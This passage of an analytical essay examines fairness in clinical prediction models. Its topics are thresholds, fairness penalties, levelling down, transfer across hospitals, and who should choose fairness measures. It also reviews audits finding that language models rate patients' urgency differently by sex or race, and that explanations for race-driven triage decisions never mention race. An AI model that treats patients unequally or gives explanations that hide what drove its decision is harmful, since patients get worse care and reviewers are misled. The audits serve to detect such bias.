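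The index also weights sensitivity and specificity equally. This is hard to defend for stroke, where a missed patient may end up disabled and a false alarm may lead to one extra appointment. A developer could instead choose each group's threshold by net benefit, which takes into account how harmful each error is.

### Changing the care instead

Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 sick men but only 80 of every 100 sick women, and that 12 of the 20 women it misses have scores just below the threshold. The hospital could give every woman in that range a second test. If the test detects five cases in six, it finds 10 of those 12 women, and sensitivity becomes 90% for both sexes without any man losing a diagnosis. If 90 healthy women also score in that range, the hospital performs 102 tests to find the 10 cases, and it still misses the 8 sick women with lower scores.

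When follow-up is cheap and harmless, a lower threshold for everyone may be simpler. Liu and colleagues chose a low threshold for their depression model because education and counselling do little harm to patients who do not need them.

Few researchers have tested remedies of this sort. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) offers a benchmark for one of them, in which software passes some skin images, mammograms or chest X-rays to a clinician. The benchmark measures both accuracy and fairness as the clinician's share of the work grows. However, its clinicians are simulated, and real clinicians do not always reduce the differences between patient groups. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, cite a study of primary care doctors diagnosing skin disease,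 in which AI assistance increased the difference in the doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points.

### What corrections do to performance

Pfohl and colleagues (2020) ran an early and unusually broad test of penalties. They used records from Stanford's hospitals, insurance claims for about 8 million patients, and an intensive care database to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission. Combining these with race, sex and age gave 25 prediction problems. For each, they trained models with six versions of the penalty and ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10.

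They measured performance partly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but one meant to equalise the readmission scores of men and women who returned to hospital produced a larger measured difference at the highest λ than no penalty at all. As λ rose, penalties for unequal error rates or unequal sensitivity made performance worse for every group, with few exceptions, and calibration generally got worse too.

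In one exception, a penalty for unequal scores across racial groups raised the readmission model's AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The uncorrected model's AUC for white patients was 0.71. A model trained without a penalty may predict poorly for a small group because that group contributes little to the average error, and a penalty can then happen to improve those predictions. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that using penalties may make fairness appear to reduce performance more than it has to, and that constraints might achieve the same equality with a smaller loss.

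The newer studies are less uniformly discouraging, but they show that corrections are unpredictable. Souligne and colleagues first built artificial datasets, each with a known fault, and applied corrections suited to it. On average, the gap in error rates narrowed and AUC hardly changed. They then tested the corrections on 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, using seven types of model. The gap narrowed in only 22.3% of the runs with a single correction and 26.2% of the runs that combined several. The average gap grew by 7 percentage points with one correction and by 16 with a combination. The team knew which faults the artificial data contained, but a developer with real records usually has to guess.

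A few combinations did well. Reweighting combined with an ensemble of models trained on balanced samples cut a random forest's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points, while AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. The choice of model mattered even more. Before any correction, the random forest and another type of model, XGBoost, both had an AUC of 0.824, but the gap was 6 points for the random forest and 50 for XGBoost, a difference that a developer comparing only AUC would have missed.

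The intensive care study shows that a correction can look successful when judged by the wrong measures. When Al Noman and colleagues reweighted their data, false alarms fell almost to zero in every group and accuracy stayed high. But the typical sensitivity for each ethnic group, meaning the share of deaths the model predicted, was about 15% to 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the uncorrected model and the other corrections. High accuracy revealed little because only one stay in nine ended in death, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate.

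Part of this loss was probably avoidable. The reweighted model still ranked patients well, and the researchers kept the threshold at 0.5, so a lower threshold might have identified many of the deaths the model missed. Their balanced retraining worked better, reducing the false positive rate from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from about 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, with sensitivity still around 80% or higher.

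A correction can also close one gap and open another. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 sick and 250 healthy patients of each sex. They balanced the sexes in the training data and added adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's sex from the first network's internal data, and the first is trained to prevent this. Overall AUC stayed about the same, at 0.864 against 0.859.

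| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found (of 250) | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms (of 250 healthy patients) | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 patients to 6, mostly because false alarms rose among healthy men. The gap in cases found grew from 5 to 14. The groups were small, so chance could explain much of either change.

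### Narrower gaps without lower accuracy

*New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported on a method that narrowed gaps in diagnosis without lowering overall accuracy. The original paper, by Zhang and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, concerns vision-language models, which compare a medical image with written descriptions of possible diagnoses and choose the closest match.

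The method adds a penalty of the same general form as the one above, with λ set to 0.5. For each training image, it calculates a margin, which is how much closer the image is to the correct diagnosis than to the nearest wrong one. A small margin means that the model is close to changing its answer. The penalty compares the full distribution of margins in one group with that in another, not just the averages, and grows as the distributions move apart. Clinicians don't have to supply a patient's age, sex or race when they use the finished model.

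The team tested it on skin cancer in six groups defined by age and sex. The table compares it with some of the alternatives they tried.

| Correction | AUC | Largest gap in sensitivity between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Resampling | 0.96 | 31 points |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 28 points |
| Training for the worst-served group | 0.92 | 46 points |
| Conditional adversarial training | 0.97 | 27 points |
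| The new penalty | 0.97 | 26 points |

This is good evidence that a correction need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence for the new method, because reweighting, a much older and simpler technique, did nearly as well. The test images included only 8 cancers in men aged 40 or under and 13 in women of that age, so detecting one more cancer among the young men would raise their sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

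The sizes of the improvements are also uncertain, because the preprint's counts of missed cases by group do not match its headline gaps. The preprint reports that the gap for skin cancer fell from 50 to 26 points, but the counts imply a fall from 28 to 20. For glaucoma, which the team studied in eight groups, it reports a fall from 41 to 31 points, but the counts imply a slight rise, from 30 to 32.

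The uncorrected glaucoma model missed 549 of 721 cases and the corrected one missed 521, so sensitivity rose only from 24% to 28%. Missed cases fell slightly in every group, but the corrected model still missed 34 of 37 in the worst-served group, white women aged 60 or under. A hospital that judged the correction by the gap alone could reach the wrong conclusion. The reported gap makes the model look much fairer, even though it still misses most patients with glaucoma. Calculating the gap from the counts instead would make the correction look like a failure, despite the small improvement in every group.

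### Levelling down

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 80% in another. If a developer lowers sensitivity in the first group to 80%, the model becomes perfectly fair by the standard of equal sensitivity. However, it now misses ten more of every 100 sick patients in the first group, and nobody in the second group benefits.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that results like this follow from how the field measures fairness. A measure that records only the difference between groups improves equally whether the lower figure rises or the higher one falls. The penalty R, likewise, is zero when both groups are at 90% and also when both are at 80%. The error term is lower at 90%, but if the data are too poor to reach 90% in the second group and λ is large, training will produce something closer to the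 80% result.

They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers adopt equality as the goal without arguing for it. Most people who want fairer models want to help patients whom medicine has served badly, and levelling down does not help those patients. Mittelstadt and his co-authors want developers to raise the model's performance for the worst-served groups to a minimum level instead, the kind of standard discussed earlier under priority for the disadvantaged.

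The objection predates machine learning. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named it, asked whether equality could be valuable in itself if it could be achieved by harming some people and helping none. For example, it is hard to find anything good in blinding everyone who can see, even though this would make the sighted and the blind equal.

Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is one value among several. They accept that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, because it would remove an unfair difference between people, but they think it would be far worse overall. Someone can therefore think that a gap in sensitivity is bad in itself and still refuse to close it by missing more cancers. If they are right, the levelling-down objection refutes only the view that equality is all that matters, which few egalitarians hold.

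Egalitarians can also point out that some apparent cases of levelling down benefit someone. If a clinic has 100 appointments and a model fills most of them with men, flagging fewer men lowers sensitivity for men but frees places for women. The levelling-down objection applies when diagnosing one patient takes nothing from another, as when a radiologist has time to give an X-ray a second look.

Another reply concerns trust. Patients who learn that a hospital's software works worse for people like them may reasonably feel that the hospital values them less, and may stay away. That harm is real, but levelling down is a poor remedy. The model still misses one in five sick patients in the second group, and the hospital has shown that it would rather make other patients worse off than improve this group's care. Mittelstadt and his co-authors count the loss of solidarity among the harms of levelling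 down.

The objection succeeds for diagnosis when nothing scarce is being allocated. A hospital should not use the levelled-down model if the original is available. That does not excuse the original gap between the groups, since the hospital could still offer the second group an extra test or pay for better data.

### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy is mathematical. A developer who searches only the models that meet a fairness constraint cannot find a lower error than a search of all possible models would, because the full set includes every model that meets the constraint. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which the impossibility theorems describe, is also mathematical, and collecting more data cannot remove either limit.

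But the first fact concerns the best possible model for a given set of patients. Real models fall short of that, and a correction can improve them, intentionally or not, as happened with skin cancer and with readmission among Black patients. One of the stroke models, a simple decision tree, had an AUC of only 0.653 before correction. Reweighting, a balanced ensemble and adjusted thresholds together raised this to 0.757 and cut the model's very large gap in error rates by more than two-thirds.

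The conflict between fairness measures also lessens as predictions improve. In the clinic example, equal error rates gave a predictive value of 67% for men and 47% for women. If better data raised sensitivity from 80% to 95% and cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, the predictive values would be 96% and 91%, and the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5. The theorem would still hold, but the conflict would affect far fewer patients.

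A developer can roughly tell which kind of trade-off is present. If sensitivity for women keeps rising as the training data include more women, the gap comes at least partly from too little data. If sensitivity has stopped rising, more records of the same kind will not help, but a new measurement might, such as a blood test that separates high-risk women from the rest. If the gap disappears when the developer compares men and women with equally severe disease, the model already treats similar patients alike.

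Researchers seldom collect more or better data on the group a model serves worst. The studies above all corrected models using existing records. They show how much performance a model loses when it is corrected this way, but the loss might be much smaller with better data.

### Moving to another hospital

A correction depends on the patients a developer used to design it. In the earlier example of mild and severe disease, a test detected 88% of sick men and 74% of sick women, because 80% of those men but 40% of those women had severe disease. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for women until the test detects 97% of their severe cases and 82% of their mild ones. The test then detects 88% of sick women too.

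A second hospital adopts the same thresholds, but 80% of sick patients of each sex there have severe disease. Sensitivity is 94% for women and 88% for men. With a single threshold it would have been 88% for both, so the correction has created a gap and given healthy women extra false alarms.

Something similar could happen with the depression model. Liu and colleagues found some unfairness in the uncorrected model at the academic medical centre, but not among 37,673 patients in a wider research network. A correction made for the first population might have been unnecessary or even harmful in the second.

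Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a fairness correction can still work on data from a new source. They tested the models trained on one collection of skin images, without retraining, on about 12,000 images from another. The largest gap in sensitivity was 15 percentage points with the new penalty and 23 without it. But both models became much worse at recognising cancer, with AUC falling from 0.97 to 0.76 for the corrected model and from 0.94 to 0.77 for the uncorrected one. The team also cites studies of other corrections in which fairness on the original data poorly predicted fairness on other data, and in some cases the two were negatively correlated.

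Souligne and colleagues tested their stroke models under harder conditions, training them in six American states and testing them on later patients in five others. Black patients made up 9% of the training group and 28% of the test group, and strokes were twice as common in the test group. These differences may be one reason why so many corrections failed, but this cannot be checked because the researchers did not report how the same corrections performed on new patients from the original states.

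A hospital therefore has to check a corrected model on its own patients, and should test the uncorrected version alongside it. Some hospitals already look for bias locally. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) describes how New York City's public hospital system assessed two models in its own medical records system for bias. Such a check requires data on enough sick patients in each group, which a small hospital may take years to collect, and the hospital has to repeat the check when its patient population changes.

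## Do the same measures work for language models in medicine?

To check a model on its own patients, a hospital needs the model's scores, each patient's group and the true outcomes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often produce no score. They take in text, such as a doctor's notes, and write text, such as a summary or a list of possible diagnoses. Hospitals are already trying them in emergency triage, where staff decide who needs care first.

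### Text in place of a score

Checking for equal error rates means comparing each flag with the patient's true state, but a care plan can't be checked this way because there is no single correct plan to serve as the label. If a model writes four sentences about pain relief for a man and two for a woman, someone has to judge whether the shorter plan is worse. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* looks for bias in both what a language model's nursing care text covers and how good it is. Researchers have not settled on a common measure. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found studies that used accuracy scores, probability indices or percentages of representation, which are hard to compare.

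Developers can choose a fairness measure to suit a sepsis alert because it does one job, but a language model may do dozens. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on tasks that included writing teaching cases, helping with diagnosis and assessing patients' needs, and found that the biases changed from task to task. One model, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. A hospital that checked only one of these tasks would therefore learn little about bias in the others.

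Withholding the sensitive attribute is also harder with language models. The developer of a risk score can delete a column, but a clinical note may reveal a patient's background by mentioning an interpreter, an address or missed appointments. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 similar indirect details and found that models discriminated through them.

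The older measures still work when the output is a number. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (can wait and needs no tests). A researcher can count patients at levels 1 and 2 as flagged and compare selection rates or error rates between patient groups.

### The same patient described twice

The usual substitute is to give the model a case, change only the patient's race, sex or another detail of the patient's description, and ask again. If the answers differ consistently, the changed words must be the cause. The test needs no label because it compares the model's answers to two versions of the same case. It is narrower than counterfactual fairness, which also requires changing everything that group membership causes.

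*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test of this type in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having high incomes.

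Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* that such tests are easy to misread. They gave ten models 352 real cases from children's emergency care, adding one phrase at a time about the child's background or circumstances. They first ran each unchanged case five times. One model gave the same triage level all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so they dropped it because they could not have told its bias from random variation.

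Adding any phrase to a case can also change a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed its rating in 19% of cases when the child was described as Black and in 16% when the child was described as white. Comparing the Black version with the original case would therefore exaggerate the effect of race, so the Black and white versions need to be compared with each other.

A model could also pass by ignoring any text added to a case. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases, and it changed its urgency rating after only 5% of the demographic phrases, against 19% for the original. When they then added real clinical findings, the trained model rated every child as more urgent if the text said the child was having a seizure. Neither size nor medical training guaranteed this stability. One version of MedGemma, a much larger medical model, changed its rating after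 72% of the demographic phrases.

The most serious limit is that a model can pass the test and still serve one group worse. Suppose nurses record a warning sign for 90 of every 100 sick white patients but only 70 of every 100 sick Black patients, and a model flags exactly the patients whose notes mention it. Swapping a patient's race never changes the model's answer, so the model passes, but its sensitivity is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients.

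### Women and men in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of an emergency department in Boston. The cases in each pair had the same complaint, vital signs, history and medications, but one described a woman and the other a man, each with a matching first name. Five models rated the cases under four sets of instructions, which produced 374,275 ratings. The table gives the results for the ordinary instructions and for a version without name, age or sex.

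| Model | Pairs rated differently | Pairs rated differently without name, age or sex | Woman rated less urgent, per time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every figure in the first column exceeds the 5% they had allowed for random variation. The second column gives reason to doubt this. Without name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any difference in their ratings is probably random. DeepSeek's ratings differed about as often between identical cases as between a woman and a man, and Nemotron's differed more often between identical cases. The conclusion is well supported for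 Gemini, but the rates for Mistral and Nemotron could be entirely noise.

But random variation should not favour either sex, so the last column is good evidence that DeepSeek is biased. It rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 765 pairs and the man as less urgent in 356. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. When the cases no longer mentioned name, age or sex, the ratio fell to 1.00.

DeepSeek would have passed the usual group checks. The share of patients it placed in levels 1 and 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points between women and men. Among patients it placed at the same level, actual hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 points. The second result would be less reassuring if it included the swapped versions, because each patient's outcome would then count once for a woman and once for a man.

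The swap does not show which rating was right. If, among patients with chest pain and the same vital signs, women have fewer heart attacks than men, an accurate model should rate the women as less urgent. But if doctors have been overlooking women's heart attacks, that lower rating repeats their mistake. Young and Matthews also stress that their cases leave out much of what a triage nurse observes, such as how ill patients look and whether they can walk.

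### Teams of models

Some developers have several models discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that discussion will remove individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether it also removes racial differences. They took 120 real emergency cases, also from Boston, and wrote versions of each in which the patient was white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of no stated race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies rated the case separately and discussed it for two rounds, and then the model combined their ratings into one decision. The researchers tested five models, each with four arrangements for who could read whose ratings, and ran all 20 combinations through the cases three times.

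In 57 of these 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent than the white versions on average across the 120 cases. In the other three there was no difference. Of about 7,200 pairs of final decisions, 92% were identical. The Black patient got the more urgent level in 438 pairs and the white patient in 121. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, depending on the team. The effect is small but very consistent, although the runs all used the same cases and so are not independent.

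One of the cases was a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as white, all five copies chose level 3 throughout. When he was described as Black, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion all five chose level 2, so they agreed with each other but still rated the two men differently. The gap grew between the first ratings and the final decision in 12 of the 20 kinds of team.

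Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because the final record looks like a considered consensus. When they had two of the models give reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race. A reviewer who read one patient's record would find nothing wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends separately checking a model's accuracy, the stability of its answers and the stereotypes in its explanations.

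In the last step, when the model combined the ratings, telling it to ignore race or hiding race from it barely changed the gap (by at most about 0.02). Telling every copy of the model to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team.

Wang and colleagues favour a team of model copies in which each copy is given the same case with a different stated race. When every copy could read all the others' ratings, this reduced the difference between the copies given the Black and white versions by 67% to 94%. But the team makes one decision per case, whatever the patient's race, so the racial gap in its final decisions is zero by design. Leaving race out for every copy also guarantees a gap of zero, and it was about as accurate. Varying the stated race might be useful when other details in a note reveal race, but these cases differed only in the stated race.

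None of these audits included the strongest models available in late 2026, and the results differed so much between models that a hospital would have to test its own model.

### Error, reasonable response or correction?

Someone who wants equal results would consider the gap an error if the two versions describe equally sick people, as they do in the experiment, where both describe the same person. If real Black and white patients with the same notes were also equally sick, these teams would find more of the sick Black patients and raise more false alarms about the healthy ones. Wang and colleagues see the gap as an error. They argue that care should depend on what patients need and not on who they are, and that needless urgency uses up staff time and exposes patients to unnecessary tests. But if nurses' notes leave out more about Black patients, a higher rating for them could bring real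 error rates closer together.

Someone who wants accurate risk estimates would accept the gap if Black patients more often turn out to need urgent treatment than white patients with the same notes. Race can help predict this when records are incomplete, as with family history of colorectal cancer. There are two reasons to doubt that this explains the gap here. The teams also rated Hispanic patients as more urgent than white patients in 19 of the 20 combinations, and Asian patients in 18, so all three groups would need to have a higher risk that the notes don't capture. Leaving race out also did not noticeably reduce accuracy, though the accuracy test covered only 60 cases and treated the level recorded at triage as correct.

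That recorded level may itself be biased. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied 204,064 patients at one urban teaching hospital. Among patients with chest pain, nurses gave white patients an average level of 2.33 and Black patients 2.49, which is less urgent. The white patients were older, which may explain part of the gap. The hospital is unnamed, but the study went through the review board of Beth Israel Deaconess, where the Boston cases came from. The nurses may therefore be the same ones whose ratings served as the correct answers.

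This is also the best evidence that the models' behaviour is a justified correction. The nurses' gap for chest pain was 0.16 of a level, more than twice the largest average gap in the teams and in the opposite direction. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* also reports that Black patients at one hospital waited longer to see a doctor. In four of the five models, the rating for the Black version was slightly closer to the recorded level, but this is weak support. The models mostly rated patients as less urgent than the nurses had, so rating white patients as more urgent would also have brought their ratings closer.

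A correction also has to apply to the right patients. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' urgency ratings with the care that patients went on to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses underrated the urgency of 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of white patients, but they overrated the urgency of 34.6% of Black patients and 26.0% of white patients. Raising the ratings of Black patients in general would therefore reduce underrating but increase overrating. Nothing in *Disparity Laundering* suggests that the models raised the ratings of the patients whom nurses underrate.

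Nobody chose this correction, either, and its size depends on which model a hospital buys and how the copies share their ratings. In a crowded waiting room, moving one patient up makes another wait longer. Until there is evidence of a difference in need, a hospital should treat the gap as an error. If it wants to give priority to patients whom nurses have underrated, it can adopt a rule that staff and patients can examine.

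### The outcomes that would decide it

To find out whether the models are responding to a real difference in risk, researchers would need records of actual visits, including the notes available at triage, each patient's race and what happened afterwards. They could have a model rate every patient without being given their race, then compare outcomes for Black and white patients rated at the same level. Suppose 4% of the white patients at level 3 need critical treatment. If 6% of the Black patients at that level do, the ratings understate their risk and more urgency is reasonable. If the figure is also 4%, the extra urgency is an error by the standard of accuracy.

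Reliably distinguishing 4% from 6% would take about 1,900 patients of each race. The patients who matter most are those whose rating changes with their race. If they make up 8% of visits, as in the experiment, finding 1,900 of them in each race would take about 24,000 visits per race.

Choosing an outcome is difficult because staff decide much of what happens after triage. Sax and colleagues count a patient at level 3 as underrated if the patient later needed a life-saving or similarly critical treatment, and as overrated if staff used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests or scans. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than they should, this method will wrongly count some of those patients as overrated.

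In the single-hospital study, doctors did less for Black patients than for white patients with the same complaint. But *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) found that, across seven departments, Black patients had less urgent triage scores than white patients but then received more intensive evaluations. This suggests that the triage nurses had underestimated how ill Black patients were. The single-hospital result could mean that Black patients there were less ill, or that doctors underestimated their illness too.

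Researchers should therefore include outcomes that depend less on staff, such as deaths in the following days and the results of blood tests given to everyone with a certain complaint. They would also have to follow patients who went home, because a missed heart attack may show up only later.

Even good records cannot show whether the model corrects nurses' decisions, because nurses may ignore its advice or already allow for it. A hospital could find out by using the model on randomly chosen shifts and comparing nurses' final decisions, waiting times and patients' health with those on other shifts. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar and colleagues plan to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effects. If fewer seriously ill Black patients waited too long, and the patients who moved back in the queue came to no harm, there would be a strong case that the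 extra urgency was a justified correction.

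## Who should choose the measure of fairness?

A hospital that installed one of those teams of language models would rate Black patients as slightly more urgent than white patients with the same notes, even though nobody at the hospital had decided to. Ordinary prediction models create a similar problem. A developer picks a fairness measure, or doesn't check fairness at all, and the hospital takes on the consequences when it buys the software.

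One proposed remedy is joint choice, in which ethicists, clinicians and quantitative scientists decide together on measures, interventions and trade-offs. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness measures conflict, so a hospital whose groups differ in prevalence has to choose among them.
2. Choosing well takes moral judgement about which harms matter most, clinical judgement about what the label records and what follows a flag, and statistical judgement about what each measure can detect.
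3. No one profession has all three.
4. Therefore, the professions should choose together.

The premises are hard to deny, but it does not quite follow that the decision should be made jointly. One person can draw on several kinds of knowledge, as a judge does when hearing expert witnesses and then deciding alone. The argument also needs the claim that someone who decides alone will often not know what to ask the others. The program that predicted costs instead of needs supports this claim, because its developers had no statistical reason to ask a nurse about their choice of label.

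Moral judgement also differs from the other two kinds. An ethicist can show what assumptions lie behind a measure and whether a hospital is being consistent, but has no more right than a patient to decide how much a missed diagnosis matters.

### Three questions about one programme

Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 fairness measures from 42 papers (20 from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and 8 from applied ethics). Only 19 of the measures were made for healthcare, and only one, subgroup net benefit, captures clinical usefulness. These counts are probably incomplete, because the team's keyword search missed more than half of the papers, which it then found by following citations.

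The review uses three questions to narrow the choice of measure. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 patients and 300 places in a care-management programme, which it fills using a model that predicts cost. These numbers are invented but follow the pattern of the real case. For simplicity, everyone the model selects is seriously ill.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
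| Seriously ill | 300 | 640 |
| Selected | 80 | 220 |
| Selected, as a share of all patients | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Selected, as a share of the seriously ill | 27% | 34% |

The hospital first has to ask whether the status quo in its records is acceptable. If the label fairly records what matters, the hospital can compare how well the model predicts it in each group. Matos and colleagues give the example of prostate biopsies, which reliably show whether a man has an aggressive cancer. If the label may reflect unequal access to care, they recommend a measure that does not use it, such as selection rates.

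They suggest that such a measure might have exposed the cost-prediction program sooner. Plain selection rates would not have exposed it, because they were higher for Black patients, as in the table. The disadvantage appears only when the hospital compares equally ill patients. Conditional statistical parity makes this comparison, and Matos and colleagues recommend it when something like illness is a legitimate reason for selection rates to differ.

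Someone then has to decide what counts as a legitimate reason and how to measure it. Doctors can say which patients are seriously ill, but if they have diagnosed fewer of Black patients' conditions, a count of diagnoses will understate how ill those patients are, as cost does. Nurses, social workers and the patients who could not get to their appointments are the most likely to know about the missed diagnoses. Whether the hospital may use a measure that perpetuates this gap is a moral question.

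The review also describes a model of glaucoma surgery built from the records of nearly 40,000 patients. The gap in selection rates between the sexes was 0.134 when the model left out sensitive attributes and 0.038 when it included them. The smaller gap is an improvement only if men and women need the operation about equally often, and an eye specialist can judge that better than a programmer.

Next, the hospital asks whether to compare the predicted risks or the flags produced by a threshold. The answer depends on how staff use the score. In the real programme, flagged patients qualified automatically, but doctors also considered patients with lower scores, and for those patients it mattered that a given score meant the same thing in each group. A data scientist who has never watched the programme at work may not know that staff use the score in both ways.

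Just over half of the 63 measures depend on a threshold, and Matos and colleagues complain that researchers often choose thresholds without a clinical reason. Groups that are equal on a measure at one threshold may be unequal at another. Here the threshold depends on the budget, so if the hospital paid for 500 places next year, its statisticians would have to repeat the comparison.

The remaining question is which kind of performance to compare. For predicted risks, the main options are how well the model ranks patients and how well calibrated its predictions are. For flags, the main options include single rates such as sensitivity, summaries such as accuracy, and clinical usefulness.

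Suppose the hospital replaces cost with a better label, and the new model selects 71 Black patients and 229 white patients. These are 24% of the seriously ill Black patients and 36% of the seriously ill white patients. A doctor who sees this large gap points out that half of the seriously ill Black patients and a quarter of the seriously ill white patients have kidney failure. The programme does little for them because they already see nurses at dialysis three times a week. The other seriously ill patients have heart failure, and the model selects only from this group. It selects 71 of the 150 Black patients with heart failure (47%) and 229 of the 480 white patients (48%).

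For the doctor, the gap has almost disappeared. An ethicist might answer that people on dialysis are among the sickest patients in the hospital, and that "does little" may mean only that the programme prevents few hospital stays. A statistician would ask whether the programme had been tested on enough dialysis patients to know. Each could be right, and the formula for sensitivity does not determine which patients to include in the denominator.

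The review also recommends comparing how well a model ranks patients in each group, provided calibration is checked too, and using subgroup net benefit where there is a clear clinical rationale. It calls equalised odds "inadvisable despite being widely used", because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one number. The review accepts comparing the two rates separately, with caution, so its objection to combining them does not refute the case for equal error rates. These recommendations are the judgement of nine researchers, who did not test them in simulations or on patients' records.

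Even after choosing a measure, the hospital has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large. Matos and colleagues note that a gap between an AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may have quite different clinical consequences than a gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than pursue equality above all else.

### The limits of technical fixes

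In 2020, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues argued in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* that technical corrections have ethical limits whichever measure of fairness they use. Two of the four authors worked in the bioethics department of a children's hospital, one in the same hospital's critical care unit, and one at an AI institute.

Their main worry is that once a developer has corrected a model, staff may regard it as objective and stop looking for unfairness elsewhere. Correcting a model also requires calculating how much bias has affected a group's health. This is difficult because the effects of biology, prejudice and poor access to care are hard to separate, and only some of the resulting differences belong in a prediction.

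They also warn against mistaking fair predictions for fair outcomes. Suppose the care-management model selects 32% of the seriously ill patients in each group, or 96 Black patients and 204 white patients. If 60% of the selected Black patients and 90% of the selected white patients can get to the appointments, the programme reaches 19% of all seriously ill Black patients and 29% of their white counterparts. The model would pass its fairness check every year while this gap persisted. Grote and Keeling have a similar concern about "solutionism", the use of quick algorithmic fixes for injustices with complicated social causes.

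McCradden and colleagues go too far when they say that a corrected model would do worse by most measures of performance. That is often true, but most of the corrections to the skin cancer model raised its AUC. The kidney equations also showed that separating the causes of a difference is not always necessary.

Their argument supports involving ethicists when a hospital first defines the problem, before anyone has chosen a label. It also supports involving clinicians afterwards, because the harm in the example happens between the flag and the appointment. But it does not show that ethicists and clinicians must share the decision. A conscientious developer could consult them and track patients' outcomes independently, though few developers have access to a hospital's patients for long enough.

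### When developers and clinicians disagree

People who choose a measure of fairness together may not agree. In *Fairness as an afterthought*, Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023) examine eight ideas of fairness and find an obstacle to each. For example, trade secrets hinder full transparency, and extra help for one group can disadvantage another. They conclude that no definition suits every use, so developers and clinicians have to work out what is fair case by case. Gichoya also co-wrote the Matos review, so the two papers' calls for collaboration are not independent.

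In one of their hypothetical cases, hospitals facing a new wave of COVID build models to decide who gets scarce treatment. The models favour richer patients, who were usually healthier beforehand and so are more likely to recover. Some of the data scientists want to adjust the models in favour of poor and homeless patients, some want to treat everyone alike, and others want to favour essential workers. They all understand the models but disagree about values, and adding an ethicist and a doctor would not necessarily end the dispute.

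In another case, a model predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that a clinic can book a second patient into the same slot. When the model is wrong, both patients turn up, wait longer and get less time with the doctor. Clinicians object that this will mostly affect poorer patients, who miss more appointments for reasons they often cannot control. The developer and the hospital's executives reply that a group more likely to miss appointments should bear the burden, and that the hospital needs the money.

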